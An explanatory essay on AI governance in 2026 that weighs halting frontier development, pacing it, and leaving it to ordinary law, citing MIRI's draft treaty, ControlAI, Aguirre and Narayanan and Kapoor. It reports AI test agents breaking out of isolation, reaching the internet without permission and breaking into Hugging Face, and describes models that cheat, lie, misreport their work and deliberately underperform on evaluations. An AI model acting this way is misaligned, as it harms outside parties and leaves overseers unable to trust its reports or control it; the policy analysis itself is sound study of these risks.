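# Whether humanity can steer between halting AI development and unmanaged deployment

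## Halting, unmanaged deployment and what lies between

AI governance is the study and practice of deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence, how fast, and under whose supervision. One of its main disputes concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some people want companies to stop building stronger ones. Others want development to continue under the same general laws as other software. A third group wants to slow and supervise development without stopping it, and much of the argument is about whether anyone could do that.

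The question became pressing in 2026 for two reasons. First, AI models now help build AI, writing most of the code at the companies that develop them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Second, in July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a hacking test on roughly 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they contacted one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic harm.

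### Development and deployment

Development means training more capable models, and deployment means releasing and using them. Public debate often confuses the two. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that many people who hear about slowing AI imagine ChatGPT being switched off, although companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and leave today's chatbots running.

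AI development can slow while deployment continues, as happened at Anthropic in November 2026. The company delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In the same month it released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Conversely, a regulator could bar a finished model from the market and leave its maker free to train the next one.

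A company that uses its newest model to help build the next one is deploying and developing AI at the same time, without the public seeing either. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies and governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Rules that apply only at public release would not cover this internal use. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws also either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

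### The terms of the dispute

A halt, or moratorium, stops the development of AI more capable than today's until stated conditions hold, though existing systems may stay in use. Unmanaged deployment is the release and use of advanced AI when nobody outside the developer has the power to test, delay or stop it. Even a very careful company's deployment is unmanaged if no outsider has that power. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and oversight can keep up. In Amodei's words, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

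Proposals for pacing use a few main devices. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a stated safeguard or stop becomes compulsory. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called for rules of this kind, with strict requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it does not. A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model to develop successors for a fixed number of days after its training. Landymore reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. Embedded evaluators are one means of verification, which is any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

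The remaining terms describe what people hope for or fear from stronger models. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which may then do the same faster. It is "full" when no human takes part, and writers differ on whether the term alone also covers partial cases. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes it as not yet possible, but uses the term only for an AI system that designs its successor without human help, so both statements can be true.

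Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately, though people usually imagine the first causing the second. A misaligned model that engineers can still switch off remains under control. OpenAI argued in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became clever enough, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

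The winner's advantage is how much more the first developer of superintelligence gains than the second. If the difference is vast, a company or country that expects to come second has a strong reason to hurry. Developers lose less by holding back when the difference is small.

### The narrow path and its two pairs of dangers

People who favour a middle course often speak of a narrow path. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and an early critic of social media, described one in a TED talk in April 2025. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) starts from the question of who should hold the power that AI confers. The approach Harris calls "Let It Rip" gives it to everybody. Developers publish their models openly, governments deregulate, and every business, scientist and sixteen-year-old gets the latest system. He expects this to cause chaos, with floods of fraud and faked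 media, easier attacks on infrastructure, and misuse of dangerous biology. "Lock It Down" instead confines powerful AI to a few trusted players under heavy regulation. He expects this to lead to dystopia, because wealth and power would concentrate in a few companies or in a state that can watch everyone.

Harris's path between the two is one where AI's power is "matched with responsibility at every level". He adds that even this assumes people can control AI, which he doubts. He spends much of the talk arguing against fatalism, pointing out that an outcome can be difficult to avoid without being inevitable. His examples are the nuclear test ban treaty, US and Chinese restraint on editing the human germ line, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, though he concedes that AI is much harder than any of these. Harris argues that if everyone knew that everyone else found the present course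 unacceptable, the rational choice would be to coordinate on another, even before anyone knew what it was.

The talk is thin as a plan and more useful as a description of two ways to fail. The concrete steps he lists include product liability, limits on manipulative AI companions for children, and better protection for whistleblowers, none of which would directly slow a training run.

Those two failures concern the distribution of power, and another two concern speed. If AI advances too fast, models gain dangerous abilities before anyone has learned to test, align or defend against them. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that using AI to build AI may speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. If AI advances too slowly, people go without cures and wealth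 they might have had. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He also fears that authoritarian states would take the lead if democracies stood aside.

A plan can set the right pace for AI development and still distribute power badly. If a government licensed only three companies and held them to a slow timetable, it would address the worry about haste but give control of AI to those companies and the officials who supervise them. Chan and colleagues mention a worse case, in which a badly drafted rule lets a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Publishing every model openly would create the opposite problem. No single firm would dominate, but nobody could recall the copies, and a developer who wanted to slow down would have no way to make the others do the same.

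The two problems are connected. Very fast progress could concentrate power, since a company or state with a modest lead might turn it into a decisive one before its rivals catch up. Even someone who cares only about keeping power dispersed therefore has a reason to care about speed.

### Calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The leading laboratories carried on. The proposed pause was milder than what campaigners now call a halt, which would last until developers met certain conditions rather than for a set time. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because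 the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

An October 2025 statement shifted the target from the next model to superintelligence and sought to prohibit its development. In 2026, calls came increasingly from inside the industry and asked for a slower pace rather than a ban. Employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in July, as CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Amodei's essay on pacing followed in September, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the idea within days. Altman accepted that shifting focus to safety would have downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

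On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that he named neither a starting level nor a date. Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

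Neither company had come to support the 2023 letter. OpenAI's statement describes building smarter AI as imperative, and Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But the people who set the pace of development now said publicly that it was too fast.

### How near an intelligence explosion may be

Much of the urgency in these calls comes from an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, he reasoned, so a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether the present use of AI in AI research is the beginning of one. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see the early stage of Good's loop, while others see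 ordinary tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

The most prominent attempt to assess how near an intelligence explosion may be is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The last three signed in a personal capacity, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build.

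The authors first cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The best systems can finish research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. But they also disobey instructions, cheat and misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Some extrapolations, which the authors call tentative, date the automation of months-long research projects to mid-2028.

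Automation alone does not produce an explosion. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a growing workforce may only keep progress level. The balance depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. After full automation, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so the gains feed back into research. Progress then slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

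Ho and Whitfill earlier used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates fell between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Much depends on those two conditions. The estimates rest on limited data and a simplified model. Experiments also need computing power. If the amount they need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. Nobody outside the companies can currently determine whether it does. Training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and in fields such as biology the useful data may have to come from slow work in the physical world.

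The paper concludes that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". This conclusion carries some weight because it was signed both by people who build these systems and by academics who have long warned about them. But it relies on figures that the companies produced about themselves, and Field found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. An explosion within a few years therefore seems a serious possibility, though there is no agreed probability.

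The authors conclude that, whenever an intelligence explosion might happen, governments need the means to see it coming, constrain it and adapt to it beforehand, because it would move too fast for normal lawmaking. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, a research institute where the lead author works, lists embedded auditors, a speed limit on capabilities growth and the option to shut down dangerous experiments among those means.

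### Three positions and four questions

People who accept all the facts above still hold three different positions. Advocates of a halt want development to stop until developers can meet stated conditions. Advocates of development without special controls want companies to keep building and releasing models under general law, with no outside body having the authority to hold a model back. Advocates of pacing want development to continue at a rate that outsiders can check and, if necessary, reduce.

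They disagree on four questions. Can rival companies or states hold back together when each would gain by defecting? Can anyone measure the pace of AI and verify that others are keeping to a limit, given that much of the progress comes from software and happens out of sight? How much would extra time improve safety, and what benefits and leads would be lost by taking it? And can people get companies, governments, universities, the press and the public to act before the decisions are made for them?

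## The case for halting

Advocates of a halt mostly agree with advocates of pacing about the dangers, but the two groups disagree about whether a slow approach to superintelligence would be safer than a fast one. One of the most detailed cases for stopping comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley founded in 2000. MIRI began by working on the technical problem of alignment and shifted towards policy from 2023, worried that companies would build advanced AI before anyone solved it.

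Advocates of halting argue that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, that a failure of control could be permanent, and that developers cannot tell in advance which new model will be the fatal one. They conclude that slowing down only delays the failure, and that the safe course is to stop well short of the danger until somebody knows how to continue without losing control.

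### Testing the four steps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base the first step of the argument on how companies make AI models. An automated process adjusts up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell with certainty from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or set them by hand to give it a particular goal. Easier problems also remain unsolved. Users can still trick models into producing material that developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

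These faults show that present training methods are unreliable, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is consistent with this. Experts differ widely on whether the faults will persist in much more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading AI conferences what would follow if AI outperformed people at every task. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, while most gave a lower figure.

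MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But a 10% risk justifies a halt only if halting reduces the risk by more than the alternatives would, and Scher and colleagues concede that a secret project might build superintelligence despite an agreement.

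On the second step, the permanence of failure, they separate loss of control from other dangers. Humanity could probably survive an AI-assisted war or epidemic and change course afterwards, but not if it permanently lost power to a system it could not stop. A critic can answer that failures so far have been recoverable, including the July attack, whose exposure helped persuade the industry's leaders to call for restraint. If failures grow gradually, people can learn from smaller disasters before larger ones occur.

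MIRI replies that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in models too capable for anyone to stop, and that nobody can count on a warning. This is possible but hard to test, because the decisive evidence would arrive too late. The possibility is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that failure is likely.

The third step has firmer support. Researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Testing finished models is of limited help because a model may deliberately perform badly, a problem that MIRI's *Summary* of its work on governance scenarios raises. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should set limits low, and add that a late halt would be harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control the computers that can run it as well as those that can train its successor, and by then the chips will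 be in more places.

People who favor halting AI development disagree with those who favor pacing it about the fourth step. Like pacing, a halt is a delay that helps only if people use the time well. But during a halt, researchers work on alignment while models stay at roughly their present level, whereas under pacing they work while models slowly become more dangerous. The main reason to accept that extra danger is that stronger models could be useful to study and might solve alignment problems themselves.

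Scher and colleagues warn that early models may be too weak to solve the alignment problem, while models strong enough to solve it may already be beyond control. But they allow that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. The claim that slowing down only delays failure therefore holds only if safety research would still fall short at a slower pace of development.

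Some people who share MIRI's fears favor slowing the arrival of superintelligence over a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published in July by six authors including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread that arrival over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Kokotajlo argued that delay gives society more time to solve the problems. Both men had given MIRI feedback on its proposal for a halt.

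### Four responses to advanced AI

MIRI came to prefer a halt by comparing four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated each response on four dangers, including lock-in, in which the world becomes stuck with harmful values or a lasting tyranny.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
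| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the light-touch scenario, governments leave the main decisions to AI companies, much as they do now. Barnett and Scher accept that this brings the fastest economic benefits and is the easiest course. They doubt it can last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to armies and economies. They also expect developers to release very capable models openly, which would help people make biological weapons faster than others could build defences.

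In a US national project, the American government would lead a race to build superintelligence so it could control AI development worldwide. Central control would make it easier to keep models away from terrorists. But the project would have to move fast to stay ahead, and other powers might attack it before it succeeded. MIRI adds that even a US victory would be unstable if nobody could control the winning model, because the model would hold power instead of the United States.

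Threats of sabotage could also slow AI development. Each country would warn its rivals that it would launch cyberattacks or destroy data centres if an AI project went too far, but a mistake could start a war. AI companies would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is happening and interfere.

MIRI prefers a two-stage response. Countries would first build an off switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work on demand. They can agree on this without agreeing that a halt is necessary, and the same powers would help against terrorism. Later, perhaps after a serious accident, they would use the switch for a short pause and then for a moratorium that could last decades. Barnett and Scher admit that this plan is hard to carry out, delays the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy".

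The ratings reflect the authors' own analysis, and readers with other views about alignment would fill in the table differently. MIRI has also become more hopeful about the risk of lock-in under its preferred course. The 2025 report rated that risk as medium, no better than in the light-touch scenario, while the April 2026 summary describes it as relatively low if countries build the off switch together.

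The larger gap is that no row in the comparison describes a supervised slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes. The comparison makes a reasonable case against racing and against leaving companies alone, but not against this middle course. Scher and colleagues discuss strict licensing briefly elsewhere, arguing that regulators do not know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do.

### MIRI's draft agreement

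In November 2025 MIRI turned its preferred scenario into a draft treaty. The full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes fifteen articles with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under them would supervise training, chips and research.

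The main limits are on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, it bans further training of a model that already exists, so that companies cannot keep upgrading today's models.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods from an approved list.
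- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

These strict limits would let companies keep running existing models but not train new ones on the same scale. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A limit on chips reinforces the limits on training. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of exactly that size, working at half its rated speed, would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about 40 years to perform 10²⁵.

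MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the limits should be low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they have to allow for better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after about two years what once took 10²⁵. An analysis that MIRI's governance team published in December 2025 suggests that the factor could be 60 a year for developers catching up with a level others have already reached.

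This is why the agreement restricts research as well as computing power. The restrictions cover research into methods that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. Without them, dangerous training might one day be possible on ordinary home computers, which the authors do not think anyone could or should monitor. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but regard this case as a necessary exception.

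The agreement would leave current AI systems in use and allow new AI with narrow purposes, including medical tools and self-driving cars. The technical body could even approve training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for such work. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

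Scher and colleagues insist on a global agreement because a partial one would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without wider enforcement would gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was willing to agree to a halt, so they propose starting smaller, with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by direct contact between officials and advance notice of major training runs.

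Progress in 2026 has exposed a weakness in the proposal. It was meant to stop AI before it could automate AI research, but Anthropic's models already do part of that work with only high-level supervision. A limit on training would leave such models running, and they could keep looking for cheaper ways to build better ones. Scher and colleagues recognise that models able to do much of this work would need limits on their use too. Access to existing AI is the proposal's most attractive feature, and it becomes harder to preserve the longer governments wait.

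### Two plans that keep most kinds of AI

Other plans draw the line around a type of AI instead of the size of a training run. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Despite the similar name, it is a detailed policy plan and has little in common with Harris's talk. It has three phases:

- Phase 0, Safety. Countries pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
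- Phase 1, Stability. International institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or the actions of rogue developers.
- Phase 2, Flourishing. Scientists learn to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that people can control.

The first phase has four conditions. AI must not improve other AI, and it must not be able to break out of the environment it runs in. Developers must be able to set bounds on what a system does, and they must keep its general ability below the superhuman level. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* turns these aims into national policies, including bans on the deliberate development of superintelligence and on automated AI research, and licences for advanced AI. Before running a system, companies would also have to show that it will not use forbidden abilities.

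In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger of AI depends on how it combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth), and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He would forbid systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three and allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them. His proposal would allow a superhuman program for predicting protein shapes, because it is narrow, and a very knowledgeable general assistant, if people make the important decisions.

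Aguirre would combine this rule with limits on computing power and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Strict liability would apply to developers of systems that combine all three properties, and developers of safer tools would be protected from it. An appendix to Keep the Future Human gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. The United States would begin by asking companies to stop larger runs and could lift its pause if other countries refused to follow.

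ControlAI's plan would disrupt present AI companies more in one respect, since they already use AI to improve AI. Aguirre's plan allows more, but its boundary is harder to locate because autonomy comes in degrees and companies are adding it to general models step by step. When he published the essay in March 2025, he could describe general systems as needing constant human oversight. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents organised a break-in without that oversight. A regulator would need to decide how much autonomy to allow while companies were selling increasingly autonomous systems.

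The plans also differ in when the halt would end. ControlAI proposes 20 years. Aguirre would wait until people have the science and institutions to go further safely, then leave the choice to humanity as a whole. A fixed period is easier to explain, but scientists may not solve alignment within it.

### The statement of October 2025

The most widely supported call of this kind is much shorter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

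Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories were politically mixed. They included Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Bengio, the former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates.

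The signatories disagreed about what the statement meant. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense and only required adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the statement gives a goal but not how to reach it. It does not specify how close to superintelligence a company may come, who decides that scientists agree, or how to measure public support. An advocate of pacing could sign it and still want development to continue for years. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence of unease about superintelligence but weaker evidence of support for a halt like MIRI's.

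### Objections to a halt

A halt might never end. MIRI's conditions for lifting restrictions include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Governments may also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. A cautious official could always find one of these conditions unmet. The Executive Council must also agree unanimously to any lasting change, so if only one of China and the United States wanted to resume, the limits would stay.

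The agreement provides for a review every three years, and a country may withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, however, the coalition would make sure that the departing country could not pursue superintelligence after it left.

Critics have also suggested that a long pause could end in a sudden rush, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. In a discussion under *New report*, MIRI's announcement of the agreement, one participant replied that a body able to stop AI development could also restart it slowly. That answers the worry if the body survives, but not if the agreement collapses and every country starts again at once.

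Enforcement would be intrusive. Inspectors would work inside data centres, and governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to track the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills for restricted research. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. This is a good answer to anyone who wants an unregulated race, but it is less persuasive against pacing, which also limits companies and might require less surveillance of individuals.

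The treaty's provision for military force adds another danger. MIRI argues that countries would attack a threatening project with or without a treaty, and that setting rules and requiring countries to try other means first would make an attack less likely. Even under such rules, attacking a nuclear-armed country would carry an enormous risk.

The last objection is that halting would hold back AI's benefits. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without superhuman general AI and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks people would lose surprisingly little, because medical researchers with good tools could make much of the same progress. If superintelligence offers more, he argues, humanity can wait until it is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a fatal mistake would permanently end all benefits.

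His argument is convincing for a delay of a few years but weaker for the decades MIRI has in mind, because many people who are now old or ill would die before the benefits arrived. Justifying a halt that long requires either a high estimate of the danger or putting the survival of future generations well ahead of the interests of people alive today.

### When advocates of a halt might accept pacing

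People who want to halt AI development and people who want to proceed slowly could work together for some time before they had to settle their disagreement. Both want governments to be able to see what companies are training and to stop a dangerous run. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have real leverage because frontier AI depends on a few chip suppliers. Both points apply whether the goal is to halt or to proceed slowly, and the ability to stop training would be useful in either case.

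MIRI's case would be much weaker if its third premise were wrong. Suppose companies recorded in advance what each new model would be able to do, and outside evaluators found over several generations that these forecasts were right, including those about dangerous abilities. Developers could then approach a dangerous level of capability with some confidence that they could stop in time. Good results on tests after training would be weaker evidence, because by then the model exists and may be hiding what it can do.

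Progress on the first premise would matter too. The most useful evidence would be alignment methods that kept working as models became more capable, especially against models that researchers had trained to deceive them. If AI could do reliable alignment research while staying under human control, the trap Scher and colleagues describe would be less worrying. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

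A voluntary slowdown would not by itself persuade people who want to halt AI development. A company that takes six more weeks to build a model it cannot control still ends up with that model. To persuade them, a plan for pacing development would have to specify in advance what test result stops the work, and give someone outside the company the power to stop it.

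## The case for developing AI without special controls

Opponents of special controls on AI do not call their position "unmanaged deployment", and different opponents make four separate arguments for it. The Trump administration warns that controls would sacrifice benefits and lose ground to China. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University believe that ordinary institutions and slow adoption can keep AI manageable. Critics of the largest laboratories, including some rival executives, expect those laboratories to shape any new rules for their own benefit. Others fear giving anyone the power to stop AI, because whoever held it could also decide who may build AI.

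Some of these arguments are in tension. The administration's case depends on AI soon deciding the balance of power between nations, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to take decades. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why a country would win by being a few months ahead in a technology that spreads so slowly.

### Losing the race with China

The policy commentator Aditya Sinha recounts in The New Indian Express that, within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in Ireland. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Trump favours self-regulation, according to *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and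 Jekielek, 2026), and leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September.

The argument against special controls is that an American law binds only American companies, so a slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up. It would also postpone whatever cures and wealth stronger models would bring. The American lead is small. Amodei himself puts it at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that republishes news and commentary. The same article reports that a model released in November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up a good part of that lead.

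Kokotajlo disputes that a slowdown would simply give away the American lead. He told Burg and Jekielek's outlet that American work drives much of China's progress, so a US slowdown would also delay China. If he is right, the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. But nobody knows how large this effect is, and it would weaken as Chinese laboratories made more of their own discoveries.

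The China argument also depends on what winning means. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread an invention through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power. A rule that slows the training of new models but leaves existing ones in use would barely reduce that kind of power. And if nobody can control the winning model, as MIRI fears, coming first brings little benefit. The China argument is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but weaker against a short delay or an agreement that includes China. It is also weak against duties such as reporting accidents, which hardly slow anyone down.

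### Methods, applications and adoption

The most developed case for relying on ordinary institutions is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but gradually. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies. The word "normal" confused some readers, so in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explained that they did not mean AI is mundane or predictable.

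The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating methods, applications and adoption. Methods are inventions, such as the large language model, that let computers perform new kinds of task. Applications are the products that developers build with them. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and it spreads as organisations change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title use programming as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the application, and early adopters are people who use the editor to make simple apps.

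Progress at one stage of AI development does not guarantee progress at the next. The American medical software company Epic made a sepsis detection tool that did well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Developers also have to proceed slowly when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

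Even a finished product takes time to have much effect. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but the same delay has happened before. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

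Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even a sudden advance in AI methods would reach the economy gradually, leaving regulators time to deal with dangerous uses sector by sector. If they are right, slowing frontier AI development is less necessary than Amodei thinks. Slowing it would also sacrifice less than his critics suppose, because releasing a model three months late would hardly delay benefits that society will take decades to absorb.

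### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable. They see loss of control as the result of capable systems first gaining power and then using it against people's interests. While alignment researchers concentrate on making powerful systems safe, Narayanan and Kapoor would try to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power by giving software only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic stops.

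They also argue that the main defences against misuse such as email fraud should be in email filters, browsers and staff training, because a model that writes a persuasive email cannot reliably detect whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster. To guard against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials.

"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation uses measures such as licences, export controls and bans on openly published models to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. The paper argues that this is very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. In its view, nonproliferation also makes everyone depend on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds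 a much cheaper way to train one, a society that has neglected its other defences is exposed.

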